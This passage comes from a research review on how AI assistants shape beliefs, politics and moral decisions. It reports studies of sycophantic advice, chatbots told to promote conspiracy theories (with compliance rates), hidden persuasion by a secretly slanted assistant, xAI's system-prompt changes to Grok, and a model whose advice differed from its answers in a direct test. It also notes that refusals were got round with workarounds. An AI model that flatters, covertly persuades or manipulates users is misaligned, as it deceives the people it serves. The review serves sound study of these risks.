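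The 51.4% depends on Grok's own verdicts, although Perplexity gave the same verdict in about four in five of the cases it could resolve. Some requests were also insincere, such as those that tagged Grok to mock whoever wrote a post, and a classifier labelled about a quarter of requests as rhetorical or containing no question. Only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link that readers could check.

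Grok does worst when events move quickly. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) documents Grok's inaccurate and conflicting verdicts during the fighting of June 2025. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots in January on ten false claims in the news, and the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. A model's training text contains little about an event that happened this morning, and a web search may turn up the same rumours the user has just read.

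The best field evidence comes from AI-written Community Notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), researchers had a language model write 1,614 notes on live posts over three months and compared them with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts. More than 42,000 users rated the notes, and raters across the political spectrum preferred the AI's. The convergence argument predicts this approval from both sides, but the researchers measured whether people found the notes helpful, not whether anyone changed their mind.

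### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a demanding test because many researchers had thought that evidence barely affects people who believe them. In experiments published in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand instructed GPT-4 to talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believed. Participants' belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the drop lasted at least two months.

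*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two further experiments, run with 2,193 American adults to find out why. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their reasons. A model summarised the belief in one sentence, and participants rated how sure they were of it from 0 to 100, both before and after the conversation. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time to see which mattered.

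| What participants received | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Standard dialogue | 10.9 |
| Warning that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Dialogue presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
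| Standard dialogue | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no dialogue | 11.8 |
| Chat about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Taking away the facts removed about two thirds of the effect. No other change made a detectable difference, but the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of more than about half the standard effect. The researchers also found that larger falls in belief were associated with factual argument in the AI's messages, but not with rapport, stories or appeals to empathy. This supports Williams's point about encyclopaedic knowledge more than his point about good manners. Costello and colleagues suggest that people might be just as persuasive if they had the same evidence to hand, but few people know enough about subjects as different as the Kennedy assassination and the melting point of steel.

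In the second experiment, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 after the standard dialogue, which was still on the "probably true" side of the scale. Of those who started above the midpoint, 23% ended below it, compared with 1.5% of those who chatted about something else. The effect was also substantial among people who distrusted AI and among those whose friends and family shared the belief.

Brady and Finkel point out that these chatbots were instructed to challenge the user, which is the main reason for caution. Even the version told only to inform had to supply counterarguments. An ordinary assistant will probably say that the moon landings were real if asked, but it may simply help someone write a script about how NASA faked them. The participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to the conversation, whereas a committed believer at home can end it. The experiments show that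 facts from an assistant can change minds, but not how often ordinary use presents people with facts they did not want. People who want to spread false beliefs can also use assistants to persuade others.

### Whether political opponents move closer

Conlon and Schwardmann found convergence of 0.22 standard deviations, which is encouraging because their participants talked to an assistant that had not been set up to change their minds. However, their experiment covered individual decisions. Agreeing on the facts resolves fewer disagreements in politics, where people who accept the same evidence can want different things, and the evidence on political parties is less favourable.

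*DeliberationBench* (2026) compares conversations with language models to deliberative polls, events at which a cross-section of the public reads balanced briefings and discusses an issue in small groups. The conversations shifted people's opinions in much the same directions as the polls had. But the polls had narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points, while the conversations left it almost unchanged (+0.03). The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than their main result. It does suggest that people can learn from an assistant and change their minds without the parties getting any closer, perhaps because they don't meet political opponents.

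Researchers have had more success with chatbots built for the purpose. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes an experiment by Walter in which GPT-4o spent six minutes encouraging people to take a more moderate view of American support for Ukraine. Their positions moved closer together, and a weaker effect remained a month later, but it was limited to some participants and did little to reduce dislike of the other side.

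People who don't ask an assistant often use a search engine instead, and the difference in what they learn may be small. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) found that people gained as much political knowledge from conversational AI as from searching the web themselves. If assistants inform people as well as a web search does, they are not misleading them on balance, but they do little to repair public debate unless they reach people who would not have searched. Their reach was still modest in 2024, when about 13% of eligible British voters used chatbots for political information around the general election, according to the UK AI Security Institute.

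### Statements that a divided group can accept

An assistant can also work for a whole group at once. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues introduced the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who saw open discussion as the basis of democracy. Tessler, Evans and colleagues explain how it works in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026).

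In one system, up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts a set of possible group statements, perhaps 32 of them. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts. The system counts these predicted rankings as votes in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the winner. Members then write criticisms, and the system repeats the process using them. Because the system counts rankings and ignores strength of feeling, people have less to gain by exaggerating how much they dislike an option.

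Participants modestly preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the preference at just over 56%, where 50% would mean no preference. The machine's first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, and its revised ones gave the minority extra weight.

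A group that pasted its opinions into ChatGPT might not get the same result. The simulated election contributed most to the machine's success, and a small model trained on people's rankings predicted those rankings better than a much larger general-purpose one. Participants also never spoke to one another, so they may have agreed on a paragraph without coming to trust the people who had argued against them. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may need that trust to survive being put into practice.

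Some researchers now want to reduce human involvement further. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that people's limited time for reading and writing constrains such systems, and proposes AI representatives that deliberate on their behalf. This would allow far more people to take part, but a compromise between two people's representatives might not change what either person thinks.

The philosophical objection is that agreement may be the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises an argument by Volpe (2025), who notes that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. The original machine also did not judge whether the opinions it combined were well informed, so five people with the same false belief would get a clear and fair statement of it.

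### Agreement on the wrong answer

Matthews raises the main objection to his own argument, which is that the picture of the world Americans shared in the era of network television left a lot out. The networks relied on politicians, diplomats and other official sources, and viewers got the impression that everyone who mattered held roughly the same opinions. In 1961 the head of CBS, William Paley, fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, activists who rode buses through the South to challenge segregation.

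Experts also make mistakes. In the early 1980s most doctors thought that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers, but two Australian researchers correctly blamed a bacterium. An assistant trained on the medical literature of the time would have persuaded patients that the correct explanation was wrong. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* argues that some fringe political opinions also turn out to be correct, and that calling the alternative "moderate" is a way of dismissing them without an argument.

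Smith, the economics writer, concedes that getting everyone to believe the same thing is different from getting them to believe the correct thing. But he argues that social media gave influence to the people most willing to shout, rather than to wise dissenters, and drove moderate people away. He therefore thinks some movement back towards consensus is welcome, even though the conformity of the 1950s was stifling. Matthews adds that the television consensus could change. Within a few years, Howard K. Smith could say on air what he had lost his job for saying.

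These answers work fairly well for questions of fact. A patient in 1983 who trusted an assistant would have been wrong about ulcers but right about many other things, and would probably have done better than someone who trusted a neighbour or a faith healer. The researchers who corrected the experts could test their idea, and they needed other researchers to take it seriously much more than they needed the public to believe it in the meantime. However, people who rely on a shared source may also lose the variety of ideas from which such corrections come.

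The answers are weaker for questions of value. The argument about the Freedom Riders was mainly about justice, and no body of experts could have settled it. Average opinion would not have helped either, since a Gallup poll in 1961 found that most Americans who had heard of the Freedom Riders disapproved of them. The consensus changed because activists kept defying it, at considerable risk. An assistant can avoid taking the majority's side by setting out both positions, as Gemini mostly did in the Washington Post's test. But this gives up much of the promised agreement, because people who accept the same facts about immigration can still want opposite policies.

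## The view that the outcome depends on who steers the assistant

On the third view, the same model could encourage someone to apologise to a colleague or to get revenge, so the outcome depends on who sets its aim. Developers can set it in training, businesses can set it in the system prompt, and governments can pressure both. Users also steer the model when they ask for the best case against their own opinion or for a speech in its favour.

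This view depends on assistants being able to move people in either direction, and on whoever controls a popular assistant being able to do this to people in everyday use. Experiments support the first claim well, but the evidence for the second is much weaker.

### Making the same people stricter and more lenient

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could shift the same person's moral judgements both ways. They asked 53 young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong to rate eight acts, such as a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four acts, the chatbot discussed the act and had hidden instructions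 to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. For the other four, it chatted about something neutral, such as cats and dogs.

When participants had judged an act harshly, their average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and was 6.8 two weeks later. When they had judged it mildly, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later, although this result comes from only 26 people. Average ratings barely changed after the neutral chats.

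The paper reports that the effects grew over the two weeks, but the evidence for this is weak. The further changes after the first day were not statistically significant. Harsh ratings also fell in the neutral condition, as unusually high ratings tend to when people rate the same thing again. They fell by more than the ratings the chatbot had already lowered, so the gap between the two conditions narrowed for these acts.

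The chatbot also always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, never further in the direction they already leaned, so the experiment did not test amplification in the strict sense. Some of the change may have come from spending five minutes thinking about the act, which the neutral chats never mentioned.

Participants found the chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that participants did not notice its influence. This is indirect evidence, since people can notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still like it. Participants' views on how severely to punish the acts changed little, so it is unclear whether they would have treated anyone differently.

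### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Experiments on politics are far larger. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. On a 0-to-100 scale of agreement, models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on average, and models told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. About 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

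Tailoring the arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points of persuasion, although people often worry that assistants will use personal data to manipulate them. The amount of information mattered more, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points.

This also reduced accuracy. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A model that has to make so many claims may run out of accurate ones. The false claims do not seem to explain why people were persuaded, because telling another model to make things up lowered its accuracy without making it more persuasive.

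People outside large companies could also do this, so rules that bind only the biggest developers would not stop them. The researchers trained a model to predict which of several draft replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose the replies of a small, freely available model. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

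Similar methods work on voters during real campaigns. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for one of the two leading candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. Preferences shifted more than they typically do after a video advertisement, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. However, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

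### From opinions to actions

Opinions are only part of collective behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and nuclear disarmament. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. A persuasive conversation with an AI, lasting about seven minutes, raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. In the first experiment, people also gave more of a bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition, but the increase was only about eight pence.

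These results show that an assistant can increase giving and civic action when someone sets it that task. They also show how it could amplify existing tendencies. Opinions changed most among people who did not already support the cause, but signing rose most among people who did. This analysis was exploratory, but if it holds, someone who wanted to inflame a conflict could use an assistant to get people who were already angry to act, without having to convert anybody.

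Instructing models to supply information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures. Across models and instructions, the effect on opinions had no detectable correlation with the effect on signing. Experiments that measure only opinions are therefore a poor guide to what an assistant can get people to do.

### Promoting false beliefs

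The previous section described conversations with AI that reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Such conversations can also increase it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it. Nine in ten of the theories were false, according to an automated fact-check. The table gives the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

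| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without an instruction to be accurate, the models were about as effective at raising belief in a theory as at lowering it. In the experiments with the first two versions of GPT-4o, participants also rated the arguments for the theory as stronger than a separate group rated the arguments against it. Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate reduced its ability to promote a theory by about two thirds but barely affected its ability to debunk one. Some of the remaining promotional effect came from true statements that the model arranged to suggest a false conclusion, which a fact-checker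 would miss by checking each claim separately.

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to promote the theory and argued against it, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. So a developer's choices can limit what everyone else can do with a model. Claude, Gemini and Grok complied in 88% to 97% of conversations, which suggests that not all developers made the same choice.

Two further results favour the truth. When a model corrected the false claims straight afterwards, belief in the theory fell below its starting level. Participants in the last experiment also wrote a social media post about the theory and said how likely they were to share it. Debunking cut the proportion who would post in support of the theory by 24 percentage points. Claude and Grok, when promoting it, each raised that proportion by less than 9 points, and neither rise was statistically significant. People may be more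 careful about what they pass on than about what they privately believe. If so, false beliefs created by an assistant would spread less than its effect on individuals suggests. The posts were never published, though, so the experiment measured only what people intended to share.

### Slanted help with writing

An assistant can influence people without arguing with them. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. The researchers gave some of them suggestions for finishing their sentences, slanted towards one side. These writers ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who saw no suggestions. Even those who accepted none of the suggestions shifted, and about three quarters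 of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced. A disclaimer that the AI could make mistakes did not reduce the shift.

Writing is one of the main uses of ChatGPT, so this situation is common, although few emails concern issues like the death penalty. Slanted search results can have a similar effect. *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, an experiment on ranked-choice voting, found that the slant of the information strongly affected people's attitudes, while a flattering tone had a smaller, separate effect. The choice of facts may therefore influence opinions on unfamiliar policies more than sycophancy does.

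### What happened when xAI changed Grok

Grok is the best-documented case of a company altering a popular assistant's politics. In February 2025, users found that xAI had added an instruction to Grok's system prompt that stopped it from naming Elon Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. Platformer reports that the company blamed an employee and removed the instruction. In May, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or sinus treatments.

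xAI changed the system prompt again in July, after Musk complained that Grok was too "woke". In one answer, Grok said that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" (Fortune, 2025). To measure the change, the New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under the successive system prompts (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*). By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues (FlowingData, 2025).

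Grok also praised Hitler that month and called itself "MechaHitler" (PolitiFact). xAI admitted that Grok 4 had been looking up Musk's opinions when users asked what it thought. The company's new instruction told the model to rely on its own "independent analysis" (The Decoder, 2025). The episode suggests that an owner can easily change what an assistant tells millions of people, but cannot easily control the result. It does not show whether Grok's users changed their minds. Users spotted the crudest changes quickly, partly because Grok answers in public on X. They would have had more trouble noticing a subtle change in private chats.

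Assistants can also lean one way without an obvious instruction. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes a test in which researchers made models pick one candidate in each of nearly 500 American midterm races. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT chose the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI objected that the test used the interface for programmers and did not reflect ChatGPT. Sizov (2026) reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, a Ukrainian news article, that the consumer apps refused to answer, but the lead researcher later got similar recommendations from them with simple workarounds. If these leanings come from training and nobody chose them, knowing who steers an assistant will not fully explain its influence.

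### Why persuasion may fail outside a study

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that people have greatly overestimated what AI can do to elections. Their main evidence is that other attempts at mass persuasion have worked badly. Campaigns and their supporters spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 American elections, yet an analysis of 40 field experiments put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on voters' choice of candidate in general elections at zero. Researchers who removed political adverts from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election found no effect on knowledge, polarisation or turnout.

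Simon and Altay say this is partly because many voters have been loyal to a party since early in life and choose which sources to trust. Voters also see many other messages, so a new one may not reach them. Even a message that corrects a false belief may not affect their vote. Fact-checks reliably make people's beliefs more accurate, but barely change how they feel about candidates.

In a persuasion experiment, participants are also paid to talk with the chatbot, and no other source competes for their attention. In ordinary life, few people seem to consult assistants about elections. Sizov cites an October 2026 Pew survey in which only 8% of Americans said they used chatbots for information about the elections.

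The comparison with advertising is inexact because adverts interrupt people, whereas people go to an assistant for help and may trust its answer. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. But frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, so people may not become easier to persuade as they get used to assistants.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

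Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the two positions against each other. They built an assistant resembling ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. The rest used the ordinary version. At the end, some of those with the ordinary version had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

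The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that in a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by one point.

Part of the explanation is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the participants with the slanted assistant had seen it mention basic income, even though the researchers had picked that subject because it touches on jobs and money. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, but four in ten participants still never saw a mention. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations.

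Velez and colleagues estimate that the hidden arguments had an effect of only 0.068 SD even on people who received them, so rarity doesn't fully explain their weak influence. Timing accounts for some of the difference from the open conversation, whose effect they measured immediately, while many of the hidden arguments were weeks old. But if the open conversation's effect faded to 40% of its initial size within a month, as GPT-4o's did in the British experiments, it would still be about 0.14 SD, or twice as large. A passing remark probably persuades people less than a sustained argument does. The sentences that named basic income came to 54 words in a typical hidden attempt, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

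Users of the slanted assistant were also somewhat more likely to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. A company whose assistant argued more forcefully would probably have more influence, but the slant would be easier to notice and the company would risk losing more customers.

This is the best evidence so far on what a hidden instruction can do, and it favours the sceptics. But it mainly concerns an assistant that slips one topic into conversations about something else. An assistant may have more influence when users raise the subject themselves. Earlier in the same project, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, and gave some of them a version slanted in favour of social media. Those participants' views became more favourable by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later.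 This effect was much larger than that of the hidden arguments, but the participants had not chosen the topic.

To settle the question, researchers would need to slant an assistant's answers only on topics users raise themselves, leave users free to consult other sources, and track what they do over the following months. It would be hard to justify doing this to voters in a real election. A safer option would be to survey regular users of several assistants continuously and wait for a company to change one of them, as xAI did in July 2025. If the opinions and votes of that assistant's users then diverged from those of similar people who used other assistants, the worry about who steers the assistant would be justified. If they did not diverge even though the answers had changed, Simon and Altay would be right that people are hard to persuade even through a tool they consult every day.

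## Whether ordinary advice changes how people treat others

Most people who ask an AI assistant for advice use one that hasn't been instructed to persuade them. They describe a decision, often mention which way they are leaning, and get a sympathetic reply. The computer scientist Kentaro Toyama, who spent years on technology projects for poor communities in India, proposed a "law of amplification", which holds that technology magnifies the intentions and abilities people already have. If the law applies to advice, generous people will come away more generous and selfish people more selfish. A rival prediction is that a few minutes of chat will barely change what people want to do, because they mostly know already.

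### Thirty decisions, with and without an assistant

Conlon and Schwardmann ran the broadest test, with thirty tasks taken from other economists' work so that they could not pick ones that would favour a particular result. The tasks ranged from sharing money with a stranger to estimating a tax bill, and most paid real money.

For each task, participants read the rules and pressed a button to show which way they were leaning, such as "Send little or nothing" or "Send a substantial amount". In about a third of cases, they then went straight to their decision. In another third, they first chatted for up to four minutes with an ordinary assistant instructed to be friendly and brief. In the rest, the assistant was also instructed to help them feel confident about their leaning. Every participant experienced all three conditions.

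The researchers measured how the chat changed the gap between people with opposite leanings:

change in gap = effect on people leaning up − effect on people leaning down

The ordinary assistant lowered choices by 0.113 SD among people who leaned towards a higher number, such as a larger gift, and raised them by 0.103 SD among people who leaned towards a lower one. This narrowed the gap between the two groups by 0.216 SD, or about a fifth of the gap of about 1.03 SD without a chat.

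The assistant brought people closer together even though 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning. An extra instruction that made it more flattering raised that share to 77%, and the convergence almost disappeared (0.03 SD, indistinguishable from zero). So flattery does push people apart, as critics fear, but even the more flattering assistant left them no further apart than having no assistant.

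Few experts expected this. Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic assistant would widen the gap. The survey drew their attention to sycophancy just before this question, which may have made them more pessimistic.

The headline estimate of 0.22 SD of convergence is probably too high because three of the tasks offered only two options. When nearly everyone who leans towards an option chooses it, any wavering can only move them towards the other group. Replacing these choices with participants' certainty about the right option reduced the convergence to about 0.14 SD, which is still clearly different from zero and the opposite of what the law of amplification predicts.

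### What a narrower gap does to total giving

A narrower gap doesn't mean people are more generous. Suppose half of a group leans towards giving 50 and the other half towards giving 10. After advice, they give 45 and 15. The gap has shrunk from 40 to 30, but the average gift is still 30.

If most people had leaned the same way, the same advice would move the average towards the minority's preference. The average would rise from 18 to 21 if eight in ten had leaned towards the small gift, and fall from 42 to 39 if eight in ten had leaned towards the large one.

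Conlon and Schwardmann classed eight of the tasks as moral, and we need to look at these separately to see what happened to generosity. One was a dictator game in which participants could send part of $3 to a stranger. The experimenters doubled the amount sent, but there was a one-in-ten chance that it would be lost. In the public goods game, three players had $3 each, and every dollar they put in the pot returned 40 cents to each of them. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn the most in total if both cooperate, but each earns more individually by defecting. In a fourth task, participants played a financial adviser who could hide the poor quality of an investment.

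The table gives the average effect across the eight tasks, in SDs, compared with no chat.

| | People leaning down | People leaning up | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | +0.10 | +0.03 | −0.07 |
| More flattering assistant | +0.06 | +0.14 | +0.08 |

In six of the eight tasks, "up" was the more generous, cooperative or open choice. All four effects on choices are positive, so these results show no sign that advice made people more selfish. Neither change in the gap is statistically significant.

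The only clear effect in the table is the 0.14, which suggests that extra flattery encouraged people who already leaned towards generosity. People leaning the other way did not become meaner. If the effect is real, flattery amplified only the better tendency, which neither side of the debate predicted. But the effect comes from one of many comparisons between subgroups and could easily be due to chance.

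Results for single games are much less precise, because each task had only about 500 decisions across the three conditions. With the ordinary assistant, neither the dictator game nor the public goods game showed significant divergence. The only task that came close to significance was pricing two bags of coffee.

Two conversations about the public goods game illustrate how the assistants differed. One participant, who was leaning towards contributing little, asked the ordinary assistant to work through the payoffs. It calculated that contributing would cost the participant money but that all three players would gain if everyone paid in. When the participant asked what it would do, it suggested a moderate amount, and the participant contributed $1.61. Another participant, who was also leaning towards contributing little, told the more flattering assistant that people had let them down before.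 It agreed that protecting their own money was reasonable, and the participant contributed nothing.

### How a flattering adviser can still narrow the gap

Conlon and Schwardmann offer a simple mathematical model to explain their result. Suppose the assistant's unflattering answer would be that 30 is the right gift, and users give its view a quarter of the weight:

new gift = 0.75 × original leaning + 0.25 × the assistant's view, as the user understands it

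The person leaning towards 50 now gives 45, and the person leaning towards 10 gives 15. Suppose the assistant flatters both by moving its recommendation 8 closer to what each was leaning towards, to 38 for the first and 22 for the second. Users who expect this much flattery subtract it and still give 45 and 15. Users who take the advice at face value give 47 and 13, a gap of 34, which is still smaller than the original 40.

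As in Burn-Murdoch's simulation of political opinion, the gap can widen only if the assistant's two answers are further apart than the users' leanings, but here we can compare the formula with real choices. People who used AI at least weekly converged by 0.26 SD and less frequent users by 0.10 SD, as we would expect if people learn from experience to discount flattery. Convergence was also greater in conversations where the assistant gave more checkable facts. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary assistant reduced errors by 0.12 SD. Longer chats did not produce more convergence, which suggests that people were not simply benefiting from time to think.

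Most of this evidence is correlational, and frequent users may just trust assistants more. It is also hard to reconcile with the experiments on quarrels, in which participants called the flattering assistant fair about as often as the critical one. People who can't tell that an adviser is biased are unlikely to correct for the bias accurately.

### Whether competition rewards more flattery

If users rewarded flattery without limit, companies would supply more of it and the convergence might not last. To check, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. But about three quarters were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary assistant, and none was as sycophantic as the more flattering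 one. Sycophancy has shown no upward trend since 2024. The test covered only first replies about economic decisions, so a model could still be more flattering about a quarrel or late in a long conversation.

Participants rated the more flattering assistant slightly less useful and less enjoyable, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though that difference was only marginally significant. The choice of model made a larger difference, as participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it used GPT-5.2 rather than the older GPT-4o.

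Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that people preferred a flattering assistant to a critical one. Both results make sense if people like roughly the amount of agreement they get from assistants now. The fear that competition will keep making assistants more sycophantic would then be mistaken, but the complaint that companies have no reason to make them less so would still hold.

### Sharing £97 with a charity

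Maier and colleagues tested generosity with more money at stake. They entered 423 people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. People who had discussed the decision with an AI pledged an average of £25.8, compared with £28.3 for those who had discussed it with another person and £30.4 for those with no adviser. None of the differences was statistically significant.

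Maier and colleagues' data do not support the strong claim in their title that neither kind of advice changes behaviour. People who talked to an AI gave £4.60 less on average than those with no adviser, and the reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about £10 less to £1 more. AI advice could therefore have cut giving by a third or raised it slightly. Cheng and colleagues found an effect of 0.26 SD in live chats about quarrels. Gifts in this experiment had an SD of roughly £24, so an effect that large would be about £6, which the experiment could easily have missed.

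The researchers' own Bayesian analysis supports the same conclusion. The data were only 2.4 times as likely if AI advice had no effect as under the alternative they assumed, which they call weak evidence of no effect. The procedure also differed slightly between the groups. People with an adviser stated a provisional gift before the chat, while people without one went straight to their decision, so some of the £4.60 could come from stating a figure first.

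The conversations suggest why the advice may have had little effect. When advisers named a sum, the AI suggested £36.7 on average and the humans £35.9. But when the researchers asked the same model directly how to split the prize, it gave the charity the full £97 in all 20 attempts. The model seems to have adapted its advice to the person it was talking to. Anyone running a safety test that asked only for the model's own decision would have expected it to advise everyone to donate the full prize.

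The AI wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers and more often gave facts about the charity and reasons for its recommendations. Participants rated it as much more trustworthy and convincing, but people can evidently be impressed by advice without acting on it.

### Advice that does not adapt to the user

Advice seems to matter more when everyone gets the same advice. *Chatbot or Humanaut?* (Babin and Chauhan, 2026) found that advice from either people or AI made players more prosocial in three games, and that human advice had a larger effect. It reports that human advice increased the probability of cooperating in a stag hunt by 14%, contributions to a public goods game by 19% and gifts in a dictator game by 8%.

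In the stag hunt, each player could take a guaranteed 50 tokens or try for 100, which paid out only if the other player tried too. The appendix to an earlier version, Babin and Chauhan (2024), *Chatbot or Humanaut?*, reproduces the AI's advice, a general list of tips that could not adjust to what a reader was inclined to do. The tips for the dictator game include both that an even split might feel fair and that giving nothing would earn the most. The human advice came from people who had just played, and it appealed more to social norms.

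In a stag hunt or a public goods game, the best choice depends on what the other player will do, and advice from an earlier player is a clue to that. A gift to a charity does not depend on anyone else's choice. This may be why advice increased cooperation in these games but not giving in the charity experiment. The advantage of human advice is less certain, because some participants chose or paid for their adviser, and people who choose human advice may be more cooperative to begin with.

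People may also follow advice without considering its reasons. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, found that people facing a moral dilemma followed a chatbot's advice just as readily when it gave no argument. This held when the researchers attributed the advice to a human moral adviser. They suggest that advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma. If so, an assistant that gives a verdict to someone undecided could have more influence than one that helps someone already leaning one way. Bad advice can also influence people more than good advice. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, found that advice changed people's behaviour when it encouraged dishonesty but not when it encouraged honesty.

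Advice can also change how other people respond to a selfish act. In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior*, evaluators punished selfish decisions less severely when the person had received selfish advice than when they had received none, and more severely when the person had ignored prosocial advice. The punishment did not depend on whether the advice came from an AI or a human. An assistant that endorses a selfish choice could therefore reduce the user's punishment for it, even if the user would have made the same choice alone.

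### When the assistant chooses the evidence

The clearest evidence that an ordinary assistant can make people more confident without improving their judgment comes from a number puzzle. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, showed 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule. The rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated their confidence and then received another sequence from an AI.

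Suppose someone guesses that the numbers go up by two. The sequence 8-10-12 fits both this guess and the true rule, so testing it makes the person more confident, but they learn nothing. The sequence 2-8-14 is more useful because it fits the true rule but not the guess.

When the sequences were random sets of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. Only 5.9% did with ordinary GPT-5.1, which had no instructions about which sequences to choose, about the same as with a version told to confirm people's guesses (8.4%). Participants using ordinary GPT-5.1 became 5 points more confident on a 100-point scale, while those who saw random sequences became 57 points less confident. Participants did no worse with a version told to praise them enthusiastically (11.8% found the rule) than with the ordinary one, so the main problem was the choice of examples rather than the flattering tone.

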